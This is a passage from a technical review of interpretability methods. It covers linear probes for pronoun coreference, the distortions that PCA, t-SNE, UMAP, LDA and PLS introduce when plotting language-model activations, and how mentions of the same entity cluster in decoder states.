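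The probe chose correctly for 75.9 percent of pronouns with the transformer and 64.8 percent with the LSTM. Always choosing the nearest occurrence of the same word ("she" for "she") was right 61.3 percent of the time, so the LSTM's states added little to a very crude rule. Choosing the token whose state had the highest cosine similarity to the pronoun's, with no trained probe, was right for only 48.5 percent with the transformer, so similarity alone is a poor way to extract what the last layer contains about reference.

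The probe had clearly learned some grammar. When the pronoun was singular and the transformer probe chose a noun, the noun was singular almost 99 percent of the time. For plural pronouns it chose a plural noun 72.5 percent of the time, but choosing a singular noun is not always a mistake, since "they" can refer to a noun such as "the audience". These figures don't show whether the probe had found anything besides agreement.

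### Agreement or identity

A probe can score well on ordinary text just by matching features such as gender and number, since many pronouns have only one suitable antecedent nearby. In "Mary phoned her brother because she was lonely", knowing that "she" is feminine and singular is enough to find the antecedent. The informative cases are those where more than one candidate matches, as in "Mary phoned her sister because she was lonely".

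Sorodoc and colleagues looked at these cases separately. The last column below gives the average share of pronouns in the window that referred to the right entity, which roughly measures how easy each case is.

| Pronouns for other entities in the window | Transformer probe (%) | Right entity's share of pronouns (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8 | 100 |
| At least one | 73.8 | 32.0 |
| One with the same number | 65.3 | 26.6 |
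| The same pronoun | 49.1 | 20.3 |
| One with the same gender | 48.6 | 15.7 |

Accuracy falls sharply when a competitor has the same gender, but it is still three times the share in the last column, so the probe uses more than agreement. The extra information could be something like distance or grammatical role, because the antecedent is often the most recent subject. Only 4.8 percent of the test pronouns had a competitor of the same gender, so even failing on all of them would barely have lowered the overall score.

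A second experiment came closer to testing identity. Sorodoc and colleagues took pairs of pronouns from anywhere in a document and trained a probe to make their states more similar if they referred to the same entity. When plotting the results, they used only pairs of the same pronoun, such as two occurrences of "she", and compared pairs that were about equally far apart, so that neither the word nor the distance could explain a difference. Pronouns for the same entity were consistently more similar than pronouns for different ones, and training widened this gap much more for the transformer than for the LSTM.

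Distance had a larger effect than identity, however. Two nearby occurrences of "she" that referred to different women were more similar on average than two distant ones that referred to the same woman. When Sorodoc and colleagues stopped controlling for distance, the result disappeared. They measured this with the silhouette coefficient:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette score compares a pronoun's average distance from other pronouns for the same entity with its average distance from pronouns for the closest other entity. A score near 1 means the entities form separate groups, 0 means the pronoun is equally close to both, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.25 as a null result. In documents where two entities shared a pronoun, the transformer's average score was −0.13 before training and 0.01 after it.

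Sorodoc and colleagues conclude that the models were better at grammar than at reference but had learned something about both. This seems fair for reference within a short stretch of text, but there is no sign that either model gave each person in a document a lasting marker that appeared in the last layer at every pronoun referring to them. An earlier layer might have held such a marker, since the study tested only the last layer, which mainly serves to predict the next word.

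*Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (2026) later made a similar comparison on novels, using ModernBERT, a newer encoder related to BERT. It paired each mention of a character with the previous mention of the same character and with mentions of other characters at similar distances. The coreferring pairs were more similar, and the difference grew with distance, up to 300 tokens. This is encouraging, but if the mentions included names as well as pronouns, repeated names could explain part of the effect.

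### Can the probe be doing the work?

The usual objection to probes is that a powerful enough probe can learn the task itself. This applies directly to the first experiment by Sorodoc and colleagues, because the probe sees the states of the earlier words as well as the pronoun's. The state at "she" might contain only "feminine, singular", and the state at "Mary" might contain "woman's name, subject". The probe could learn to match the two and so resolve the pronoun on its own, even if no information about Mary had reached "she". The score of 75.9 percent shows that the states together contain useful clues, but not that the model has combined them.

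The experiment on pairs of identical pronouns is less open to this objection. Both inputs are states at "she", so any difference between them comes from context. However, that difference may reflect the topic of the passage rather than the antecedent. A passage about a trial may add some legal information to the state at every pronoun in it, and pronouns in the same passage often refer to the same person.

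In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to test how much a probe can learn on its own. They gave each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and trained the probe to predict it, which it can do only by memorising the labels. If the probe does almost as well on this task as on the real one, its success on the real task is weak evidence of what the model represents. Sorodoc and colleagues cite this work but took a simpler precaution. They trained their first probe on only about 5,000 pronouns, to give it less opportunity to learn regularities of its own, and tested it on more than 45,000.

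Keeping the probe simple also helps. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which isn't about pronouns, uses linear probes for this reason. It also tests each probe only on questions absent from its training data, because states from the same chain of reasoning are very similar. A pronoun probe needs to be tested on nouns absent from its training data, not just on new texts. Otherwise, if "nurse" is usually the antecedent of "she" in the training sentences, a probe that sees the candidates can learn to choose "nurse" whatever the pronoun's state contains. A probe tested on unseen nouns couldn't name them, so it would have to choose between the first and second noun or match the pronoun's state with each candidate's.

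None of these controls rules out a probe that relies on agreement features. A control task shows that the probe isn't just memorising, but the probe may still detect only that the antecedent is feminine, for example. Only competing antecedents that match in gender and number can exclude this, so an experiment needs them too.

Agreement features are also likely to be the easiest for a linear probe to find. *Echoes of BERT* (2025) tested what could be decoded about the word at each position from the states of 25 models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Inflectional features such as number were linearly decodable throughout the layers, whereas the word's identity became harder for linear probes to recover in later layers. If information about an antecedent behaves the same way, a linear probe will still detect "plural" in late layers after it can no longer recover "consultants". Models may also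 represent singular and plural differently. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) studied noun-verb agreement in the small decoder Pythia-70M and found that features for singular were less effective than those for plural. They suggest that the model marks plural and treats singular as the default.

### Current decoders

Few studies seem to have directly tested pronoun states in current decoders. In principle, Lepori and McCoy's experiment would transfer easily to these models, because the pronoun comes at the end of the sentence and the words before it are enough to identify its antecedent.

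*Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) measures only behaviour, so it does not supply the missing experiment. Zhang and colleagues gave five decoders, from GPT-2-XL to Mistral-24B, texts from psychological experiments. In one, a mechanic kicks a metal chair, and a later sentence mentions "the metal furniture". They recorded each model's surprisal at the anaphor (−log₂ of the probability it gave each token) and its answers to a question about the antecedent. Surprisal tended to be lower when the antecedent was closer or when the text's title had drawn attention to it, much as people read faster in those conditions. Competing objects, such as a desk in the same story, had little consistent effect. Each experiment had only 16 or 19 texts, and Zhang and colleagues ran no significance tests, so these are trends at best. Surprisal depends on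 what the model computed before it read the word, so it measures how well the model anticipated "furniture", not what the state at "furniture" then recorded about the chair.

Researchers still use RSA on decoders, with better controls than in 2020. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) applied it to individual attention heads. Each problem listed two entities with their attributes and then repeated one of the entities. Each had two versions, with the pairs in opposite orders, so the same last token referred back to the first pair in one version and the second pair in the other. If a head's output reflected the word, it should be similar in both versions. In one group of heads, the outputs instead grouped by whether the entity had come first or second. The last token was a repeated entity, not a pronoun, but a study of "she" would need this kind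 of contrast.

The most relevant warning comes from *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026), where a linear probe could read information that Qwen3-32B, a much larger decoder, didn't use in a recall task. The study used 10,000 prompts that each described eight characters, with four sentences per character that implied a trait such as "patient" or "brave". A probe on the states at the full stops in layer 45 of 64 identified the current character's trait almost perfectly, and it was also good at identifying the previous character's trait from the same state. The model stored the two in largely separate directions. When it had to recall who had a given trait, it used only the information stored at that character's own sentences, not the copy at the next character's sentences.

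If states at pronouns work similarly, a probe could recover "sister" from "she" just because the sister was the last person mentioned, even when the pronoun refers to Mary.

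## How activations are projected into few dimensions, and what that distorts

A probe reduces a state to one answer, such as which noun a pronoun refers to. Researchers often plot the states at "Mary", "sister" and "she" to see how they lie relative to one another. A state in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers, so plotting it in two dimensions requires a projection, a map from states to fewer dimensions.

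Principal component analysis (PCA), t-SNE and UMAP use only the states, while linear discriminant analysis (LDA) and partial least squares (PLS) also use labels, such as the correct antecedent of each pronoun. Colouring a PCA plot by label doesn't change where the points go. LDA and PLS use the labels to position the points, so clusters that match the labels are much weaker evidence that the states encode them.

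### Methods that work from the states alone

The input to PCA is a table X with one row per state and one column per dimension. Subtracting the average row gives X_c, which PCA then factorises:

X_c = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are the principal components, directions at right angles to each other. The states vary most along the first. The second is the direction of greatest variation among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. If V₂ contains the first two columns, the coordinates on the plot are

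Z = X_c V₂

The explained variance of component k is its share of the total variance:

r_k = σ_k² / (σ_1² + σ_2² + …)

where the σs are the numbers on the diagonal of Σ. As de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, explain, no other linear map to two dimensions keeps more of the variance. PCA therefore preserves the overall spread of the cloud as well as a flat picture can.

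A plot of the first two principal components may not preserve the distances between points very well. The share of variance these components explain is also the share of the average squared distance between pairs of points that the plot preserves. De Bodt and colleagues applied PCA to 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had turned into vectors of 768 numbers. The first two components explained 6.6 percent of the variance, and the plot was a fuzzy cloud. For a set of mouse brain cells, after some preprocessing, they explained 49.1 percent.

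t-SNE starts from the distances between states. If d_ij is the distance between states i and j, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, give the affinity of i for j as

p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²), summed over all k ≠ i

The affinities of each state add up to 1. A setting called perplexity determines roughly how many neighbours share most of that total, and t-SNE adjusts σ_i for each state to match it. It then averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) and divides by the number of states to get p_ij. On the plot, the affinity q_ij of two points is proportional to 1 / (1 + their squared distance). t-SNE moves the points around to minimise

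Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij), summed over all pairs

A pair with a large p and a small q adds a lot to this sum, so close neighbours tend to stay together. If two states were far apart before projection, p is tiny, and the sum changes little whether they end up 10 or 20 units apart.

UMAP links each state to its nearest neighbours in a weighted graph. *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* explains that UMAP then arranges the points so that a similar graph of the plot matches the first as closely as possible, as measured by cross-entropy. De Bodt and colleagues describe both methods as balancing attraction among neighbours against repulsion among all points. UMAP's stronger attraction makes its clusters more compact. Both methods mainly preserve neighbourhoods, and their axes have no meaning.

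### Methods that use labels

LDA looks for a direction w along which the classes are far apart and each class is compact. It maximises

(wᵀ S_B w) / (wᵀ S_W w)

where S_B measures the spread between the class averages and S_W the spread within the classes. With k classes there are at most k − 1 such directions. For "Mary" against "sister" LDA gives a single axis, and a flat plot needs a second one from elsewhere. The plot preserves whatever separates the classes and little else.

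PLS maximises the covariance between the projected states and the labels:

cov(X_c w, y)², with |w| = 1

This squared covariance equals the squared correlation between the labels and the states' projections onto w, times the variance of those projections, times the variance of the labels, which is fixed. PLS is therefore a compromise between predicting the labels and, like PCA, finding a direction of high variance. For two classes, the first PLS direction runs from one class average to the other.

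The division isn't perfect, because some versions of UMAP also use labels. A plot's caption needs to mention whether the projection used labels, since readers can't tell from the picture.

### Two examples with language models

Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, plotted vectors from GPT-2 and LLaMa-7B as the models processed books from before 1919. A version of the work appeared in 2026 in ICLR Blogposts, a track of a machine learning conference. The main finding is that the outputs of attention and the outputs of MLPs occupy separate regions throughout the middle layers. Both PCA and UMAP show the separation, in both models. (They give the first model as GPT-2 Large but describe 12 layers, the number in the smallest GPT-2.)

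Much of the work was preparing the vectors for plotting. In the middle layers, the first token of each text has a far longer vector than the other tokens, so Ning and colleagues usually left it out. Vectors are also longer in later layers, so for many plots they scaled every vector to length 1. They used PCA without subtracting the mean, to keep the origin in place, and often averaged the vectors over texts before plotting.

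Each choice is reasonable, but each removes or obscures some information. Scaling the vectors removes differences in their length. If the mean isn't subtracted, the first component may largely reflect a direction that all the vectors share. Averaging over texts leaves only what depends on the layer and the position, so it would remove any sign of whether a particular "she" meant Mary or her sister.

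In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) used PCA to follow the residual stream through Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 1,000 short Wikipedia texts, they recorded the last token's vector twice per layer, before attention and before the MLP, which gave 64 vectors per text. In a single PCA of all these vectors, the texts followed similar curved paths.

They then "teleported" the vector for one prompt to various points on the plot and let the later layers continue from there. After moves in the middle layers, the vector tended to return towards its usual path, which they interpret as self-correction. However, they calculated the new vector from its two coordinates on the plot and the overall average:

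x = z V₂ᵀ + μ

This sets every other direction to its average value, so the move also erased everything about the prompt that the two components didn't capture. The return to the path may partly reflect what the later layers add for almost any input.

### What the plot leaves out

In PCA, the squared distance between two states splits into two parts, by Pythagoras' theorem:

full distance² = distance on the plot² + distance off the plot²

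A distance on the plot can thus never be larger than the full distance, but it can be much smaller, and the amount of shrinkage differs from pair to pair. Suppose that the states at "she" and "Mary" have these distances in two layers:

| Layer | On the plot | Off the plot | Full distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 4 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Later | 1 | 12 | 12.0 |

The plot shows the pronoun moving most of the way to its antecedent, but in the full activation space the two states have moved apart. This can happen even when explained variance is high, because explained variance is an average over all pairs and a poor guide to any particular one. LDA plots can also exaggerate distances, because LDA's axes are not generally perpendicular and software often rescales them.

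An isotropic cloud of points spreads equally in all directions, so each of its 4,096 dimensions holds the same share of the squared distance between points on average. A random plane therefore keeps 2/4,096 of the squared distance, or about 0.05 percent, and typical distances shrink to about 2 percent of their full length.

Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, point out that when points are all equally far apart, PCA amounts to a random projection and can produce outliers and other structure that isn't in the data. They also cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that 1,842 dimensions are enough to preserve all distances among any 10,000 points to within 20 percent. That is far more than the two dimensions of a plane, though some data need fewer than 1,842.

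The states of language models vary more in some directions than in others, so their first two principal components keep far more than 0.05 percent of the total variance. But they don't necessarily keep more of the variance that distinguishes a pronoun's possible referents. If the states vary most with position and topic, the difference between a "she" that means Mary and one that means her sister may be almost entirely missing from the plot. The PCA plane could even preserve less of that difference than a random plane would.

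*Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses 142 variants of "The man saw the woman with the telescope", which is ambiguous but becomes unambiguous when "dress" replaces "telescope". In Llama-3 and Gemma, linear probes on the last noun or the final punctuation mark detected ambiguity with at least 0.9 accuracy from layer 5 on. The sentences formed clusters in PCA plots of the states, but no clear direction separated the ambiguous ones from the rest. A plot that fails to separate two readings is therefore poor evidence that the states don't distinguish them.

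Measuring distances in the full space, rather than on a plot, avoids the distortion from projection. For one sentence, this takes two numbers per layer: the distance from "she" to "Mary" and the distance from "she" to "sister". Plotting more components also helps. To show the effect of position, Ning and colleagues plotted each of the 15 pairs of the first six components separately.

### Clusters from random labels

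A straight line can separate the corners of a triangle labeled "Mary" from those labeled "sister", however the corners are labeled. This isn't always possible with the four corners of a square, because no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

The same holds in more dimensions. In d dimensions, any labelling of up to d + 1 points is linearly separable, as long as the points are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignment such as three on one line. To see why, write 1 for "Mary" and −1 for "sister" and look for a direction w and a number b such that

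w · x_i + b = y_i, for every point i

where y_i is the label of point x_i. This is one equation per point, with d + 1 unknowns, and for points in general position a solution always exists. Along w, every "Mary" state then lands on exactly the same spot, and every "sister" state lands on another.

In Llama 3 8B, up to 4,097 states can be linearly separated by label, even if the labels are random. A study of pronouns with a few hundred sentences is far below that limit. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that even with twice as many states (8,194), half of all possible labellings are still separable.

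LDA maximises exactly the kind of separation that this result makes possible. PLS is less extreme but has the same problem. Suppose that 100 states are pure noise, with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, and that 50 of them get the label "Mary" at random. In each dimension the averages of the two groups differ slightly by chance, and the first PLS direction combines all 4,096 differences. The gap between the groups along it is about

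√(2 × 4,096 / 50) ≈ 12.8

while the standard deviation within each group is only about 1. The plot would show two compact clusters with a wide empty space between them. Real states vary mostly along far fewer directions than 4,096, which makes the gap smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

Researchers can detect this problem by finding the direction with some of the sentences and plotting only the others. If the labels are random, the plotted sentences form a single cluster in the middle. Karamolegkou and colleagues had far fewer sentences than dimensions, so a perfect score on the training sentences would have meant nothing, but they trained each probe on 80 percent of the sentences and tested it on the rest, which makes their figures informative. As with probes, the held-out sentences should also contain nouns that don't appear in the sentences used to find the direction.

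Another check is to shuffle the labels, repeat the whole procedure many times, and count how often the shuffled labels separate as well as the real ones. This shows how much separation the method produces by itself. If several states come from the same text, the shuffling has to keep their labels together. Otherwise shuffling breaks up groups that are similar for other reasons, which makes the real labels look better than they should.

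Using labels doesn't guarantee a good plot. Chari and Pachter tested how well a cell's 50 nearest neighbours predicted its type or experimental condition. Prediction was consistently worse in two dimensions than in many dimensions, even for a version of UMAP that used the labels.

### Curves from a random walk

Plots of states across layers often show a smooth curve, which is easy to interpret as a computation heading somewhere. But random steps can produce the same picture. In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus a random step:

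x_t = x_(t−1) + step_t

The residual stream is also a running sum, with each layer's contribution as a step. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) works out what PCA does to a random walk with many more dimensions than steps. The paper is about how a network's parameters change during training, but the mathematics applies to any vector that grows by addition.

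In so many dimensions, random steps are almost perpendicular to one another. The squared distance between two points on the walk is therefore almost exactly proportional to the number of steps between them. This means that nearly all such walks have the same shape, and PCA turns that shape into cosine waves. After t of n steps, the position on component k is proportional to

(1/k) cos(πkt / n)

On the first component, the walk moves from one side to the other. On the second, it goes out and comes back. Because cos 2θ = 2 cos² θ − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola, a neat arc with a turning point halfway through the walk. The explained variance of component k is

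6 / (π²k²)

which is 60.8 percent for the first component and 15.2 percent for the second. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein round the sum up to about 80 percent, although the formula gives 76.

The formula is correct. One line of its derivation divides by the total variance before centring, which would give shares of 2/(π²k²), but the derivation then makes the shares add up to 1, which corrects the error. Dividing by the centred total, (n² − 1)/6, gives the formula directly. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions also matched the prediction closely. For a walk with only 64 points, as many as Fernando and Guitchounts recorded per text, the first two components still account for 61 and 15 percent of the variance.

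An arc that looks like a random walk doesn't show that the process was random, either. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also trained the image classifier ResNet-50. PCA plots of its parameters from the middle of training strongly resembled those of a random walk, apart from extra variance on the first component because the parameters kept drifting in one direction. Yet training was clearly improving the network, which reached an accuracy of 71 percent.

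Fernando and Guitchounts' curved path could arise this way. If each layer added its own arbitrary vector, the same for every text, the average path would be a single random walk, which would appear as an arc after PCA. They didn't compare the curve with a random walk. In another analysis, they plotted each of the 4,096 numbers in the state against its rate of change from layer to layer. These plots made 10.74 rotations on average, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers as a control.

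Shuffling is a weak control here because it destroys all continuity between layers. Any quantity plotted against its own rate of change tends to circle in one direction, since it moves right while the rate is positive and left while it is negative. A random walk has continuity between layers, so it would probably show rotations too.

A better baseline keeps the length of each layer's contribution, replaces its direction with a random one, and runs the same PCA on the result. Matching the lengths matters because the contributions grow in later layers. Only features of the real curve that the random curves lack need to be explained by what the model computes.

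### Gaps between clusters in t-SNE and UMAP

The formula for t-SNE's affinities has a surprising consequence. If a constant C is added to every squared distance, each exponential becomes

exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−C / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The new factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator of p(j|i), so it cancels and the plot stays the same.

For example, suppose that the squared distance is 1 within clusters and 9 between them, so that states in different clusters are three times as far apart as states in the same cluster. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance gives 1,001 and 1,009, so the distances become 31.6 and 31.8. These differ by only 0.4 percent, but t-SNE can draw exactly the same well-separated clusters.

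Bergam and colleagues use this property to prove that even a perfectly clustered plot doesn't reveal how strong the clusters are in the data, because the silhouette score of the original points can be arbitrarily close to zero. They also prove that nearly equidistant points can yield any plot t-SNE can produce, depending on tiny differences in their distances. This matters in practice because distances in high-dimensional data tend to be similar.

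Real clusters can also disappear. In a dataset of 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, adding a single point at the overall average destroyed the clusters in the t-SNE plot but hardly changed the PCA plot. For language-model vectors of 2,225 BBC news articles, adding 220 specially placed points halved the t-SNE plot's silhouette score. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, but it also drew nearly the same clusters for a set of cells and for a version of that data with much weaker separation.

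Cluster sizes in a t-SNE plot are as unreliable as the gaps between clusters. *t-viSNE* (2020) shows three clusters with different spreads that t-SNE draws at roughly the same size. Pronouns that form a compact group in a t-SNE plot could therefore have hidden states that vary a good deal.

Biologists use these plots widely but disagree about whether they are still useful. Chari and Pachter compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after projection. Of the cells that appeared in either set, less than 30 percent on average appeared in both. The order of distances between cell types also changed, with correlations of 0.4 or below. They also trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant, and by their measures this arrangement was about as faithful to the data as the t-SNE and UMAP plots.

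Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve. They instead tested whether a cell's neighbours on the plot were of the same type. Accuracy was above 90 percent for t-SNE and UMAP, and below 62 percent for PCA and the elephant. Fewer than 40 percent of a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the original data were still its neighbours on the plot, but the new ones usually came from the same part of the data. The cell types had come from clustering, which could have favoured t-SNE and UMAP, so they repeated the test on simulated cells with known types and got the same result.

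This is a good defence of using the plots to find groups, but not of using them to judge distances between groups. Lause and colleagues agree that the plots distort distances and that researchers must check any finding in the original data. The two sides still disagree about whether the plots help or hinder exploration. Whether a pronoun approaches its antecedent is a question about distance, so both sides would advise against relying on the plot to answer it.

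More recent work also limits what readers can infer from these plots. *Ptolemy* (2026), which uses UMAP to map data analyses, says readers can conclude that two distant points are unrelated, but not that they are twice as unrelated as another pair. Even the first conclusion may be too optimistic, given the low correlations that Chari and Pachter found. Bergam and colleagues describe a 2026 theorem by Snoeck and others that any method with a fixed, small number of dimensions misrepresents neighbourhoods for almost all data. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* warns that t-SNE and UMAP can suggest trajectories that don't exist. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers nevertheless commonly interpret distances between clusters in plots that don't preserve them.

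Running the method several times with different random seeds is the minimum precaution. In the ICLR Blogposts version, Ning and colleagues did this for their UMAP plots, and attention and MLP outputs separated every time. For LLaMa, however, some runs also had a few outliers so far away that all the other points were squeezed into a small area. Two of these outliers nearly overlapped on the plot, although their vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.08. Adjusting the settings for a day didn't eliminate the problem.

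Repeated runs reveal accidents of a single run, but not distortions that occur every time, like the cancelling constant in t-SNE. Detecting those requires a check in the full space, which for clusters can be the silhouette score of the original states or the share of each state's nearest neighbours that belong to the same entity. De Bodt and colleagues also recommend reporting how many neighbours the plot preserves and removing the axis tick marks, because tick marks suggest that distances are measurable.

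### Axes that change between layers

A series of plots, one per layer, can show how activations change through a model, but if each plot has its own PCA, the axes differ between plots. Some of these differences are harmless. A principal component is equally valid with its sign reversed, so "she" might jump from (2, 1) to (−2, 1) even though its activation hasn't changed. All the other points flip with it, so the distances within each plot stay the same.

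The distortion is worse when the projection plane changes between layers. For example, say the difference between the states at "she" and "Mary" is (3, 0, 1) in two successive layers. If the other states in the first layer vary most along dimensions 1 and 2, the plot shows a gap of 3. If those in the next layer vary most along dimensions 2 and 3, the plot shows a gap of 1. The pronoun appears to move closer to its antecedent only because the states at other words have changed. Separate runs of t-SNE or UMAP don't share an orientation, so positions in their plots can't be compared.

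The solution is to use one basis for all layers, as both Ning and colleagues and Fernando and Guitchounts did. However, layers with longer vectors then have more influence on the result unless the researchers rescale the vectors. The largest differences in the combined data may also be between layers, which leaves little of the plot to show differences between words. Subtracting each layer's average before the PCA avoids this, but also hides any movement that all the states share.

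For following states from layer to layer, sharing a UMAP layout is riskier than sharing a PCA projection. *Ptolemy* uses a version of UMAP that learns a fixed map, so the same item always lands in the same place. But when Chari and Pachter put evenly spread random points through a UMAP map learned from cell data, the points took on a structure similar to that of the cells. States from a new layer could likewise appear to form the clusters of the layer the map was learned from. A fixed linear map, such as PCA's, leaves evenly spread points in a single cloud.

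## How mentions of the same entity cluster

If a model represents several mentions as referring to one entity, the states at those mentions may lie close together and far from the states at mentions of other entities. Researchers can check this by comparing distances among the states. They have mostly done this with names, because large datasets link each name in a text to a particular person, place or organisation.

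A model that clustered mentions only by spelling would group different entities that share a name (ambiguity), such as Georgia the country and Georgia the US state. It would also separate mentions of a single entity that has several names (variability), such as the rugby team called both "Māori All Blacks" and "NZ Maori".

Sakata, Yokoi and colleagues (2023), in *Geometric Locality of Entity Embeddings in Masked Language Models*, investigated whether BERT-style models keep entities apart. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, investigated the same question in decoders.

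### Purity and inverse purity

The 2025 method starts by averaging the states at all mentions of an entity, which gives the entity's centroid. Each state then joins the cluster of whichever centroid is nearest. The purity of a cluster is the share of its states that belong to its most common entity. The inverse purity of an entity is the share of its states that joined its own cluster. F1 combines them:

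F1 = 2 × purity × inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity)

Suppose that "Oxford" occurs eight times, four times for the city and four for the university, and that each state is a single number. The city's states are 1, 2, 3 and 10, with a centroid of 4. The university's are 7, 8, 9 and 12, with a centroid of 9. The city's 10 is closer to 9 than to 4, so it joins the wrong cluster:

| Cluster | States in it | Purity | Inverse purity | F1 |
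|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 1, 2, 3 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.86 |
| University | 7, 8, 9, 10, 12 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 4/4 = 1 | 0.89 |

For the whole set, purity is an average weighted by cluster size, and inverse purity is an average weighted by each entity's number of mentions. Here both are 7/8. They are equal unless some cluster contains more states from another entity than from its own, so the overall F1 is usually close to the accuracy of a nearest-centroid classifier.

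### Names in five decoders

Sakata and colleagues tested GPT-2, Llama-2 7B and 13B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B on ZELDA, a dataset for training systems that link names to entities. They excluded entities with fewer than five instances, which left 7,877 entities in 164,516 sentences. For each name, they used the state at its last token.

Because of the causal mask, the state at "Georgia" in "Georgia borders Armenia" can't reflect "Armenia". The researchers therefore gave the model every sentence twice in a row and used the state at the name in the second copy, which can draw on all of the first. The results show what a model can compute about a name when it has the whole sentence. In ordinary text, the state at a name that opens a sentence can draw on much less context.

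They measured a name's ambiguity by the entropy of the entities it refers to:

H = −Σ p log p

where p is each entity's share of the name's occurrences. "Ohio" refers to the state 198 times and to the river 12 times, which gives 0.22 with natural logarithms. "Oxford" refers to the city 26 times, the university 13 times, and a town in Mississippi and a parliamentary constituency 6 times each, which gives 1.20. An entity's variability is the average edit distance between its names, divided by the length of the longer name in each pair. "Emmy" and "Emmys" differ by one letter out of five, or 0.2.

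The researchers then plotted F1 against each kind of difficulty and took the area under the curve, which is roughly the average F1 across levels of difficulty. These are the areas for Llama-2 7B, after they had used LDA to reduce the states to 20 dimensions:

| Layer | Ambiguous names | Variable names |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before the first layer) | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
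| 8 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 24 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 32 | 0.88 | 0.64 |

Both scores rise steeply in the early layers. Over the whole dataset, F1 peaks around layers 6 to 8, about a fifth of the way through the model. After that, the score for variable names falls steadily, while the score for ambiguous names dips slightly and recovers. So the last layers still separate the two Georgias but no longer group the rugby team's names as well. Sakata and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word interferes with identifying the entity. Repeating each sentence may strengthen this interference, because the model can find the next word in the first copy.

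FastText, a baseline of word vectors that ignore context, scores 0.61 on variable names. GPT-2's best layer reaches 0.66, and the four larger models reach 0.82 to 0.84. Similar spelling therefore accounts for a good part of the grouping, and context adds a clear improvement only in the larger models. Even in those models, scores drop when the names for an entity are very different. For cases like the basketball team Saski Baskonia, which was also called Taugrés, Llama-2 7B's F1 is about 0.5.

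Random vectors score 0.67 on ambiguous names, even though they contain no information about entities, because they differ at every occurrence and each name has only a few candidate entities. GPT-2 probably scores higher than Llama-2 before the first layer (0.54 versus 0.38) for a similar reason. It adds position information to each word's vector at the start, so two occurrences of "Georgia" already differ. Llama-2's score then rises from 0.38 to 0.81 in a single layer, but some of that rise may come simply from occurrences of the same name getting different vectors, so the improvement over 0.67 is more informative than the improvement over 0.38.

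### Why random vectors score 0.99

Over the whole dataset, the F1 of random vectors depends almost entirely on the number of dimensions:

| Dimensions | Llama-2 7B | FastText | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | – | 0.87 |
| 4,096 | 0.93 | – | 0.99 |

In 4,096 dimensions, random vectors beat the language model. Sakata and colleagues attribute this to the curse of dimensionality, the tendency of distances to become uninformative in high dimensions. The mechanism is simple. Every state is part of its own entity's centroid and pulls that centroid slightly towards itself. If an entity has n mentions, and each state consists of d random numbers with a variance of 1, the average squared distances are

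to its own centroid: d (1 − 1/n)

to any other centroid: d (1 + 1/n)

An entity in this dataset has about 21 mentions on average. With 4,096 dimensions, the squared distance from a mention's vector to its own entity's centroid is about 3,900, and the squared distance to another entity's centroid is about 4,290. That gap is roughly ten times the random variation in the difference, so nearly every vector falls in the right cluster. With 20 dimensions, the squared distances are about 19 and 21, and the random variation is larger than the gap. Since there are nearly 7,900 other centroids, at least one is almost certain to be closer to the vector than its own.

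Each state gains an advantage from being included in its own centroid. Leaving it out would remove this advantage in any number of dimensions, but Sakata and colleagues instead reduced the dimensions to 20. At that size, random vectors score almost nothing, while Llama-2's F1 (0.90 in the main text, 0.91 in the appendix) is already close to its full-space score. They conclude that a low-dimensional subspace in the early layers contains the information that identifies entities.

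The score of 0.91 is weaker evidence than it seems that the models identify entities. FastText scores 0.85 in 20 dimensions without using any context, because most names in the dataset refer to only one entity, so a method can get most of the score just by giving every mention of a name the same vector. The separate results for ambiguous and variable names are better evidence.

### Did the projection use the test data?

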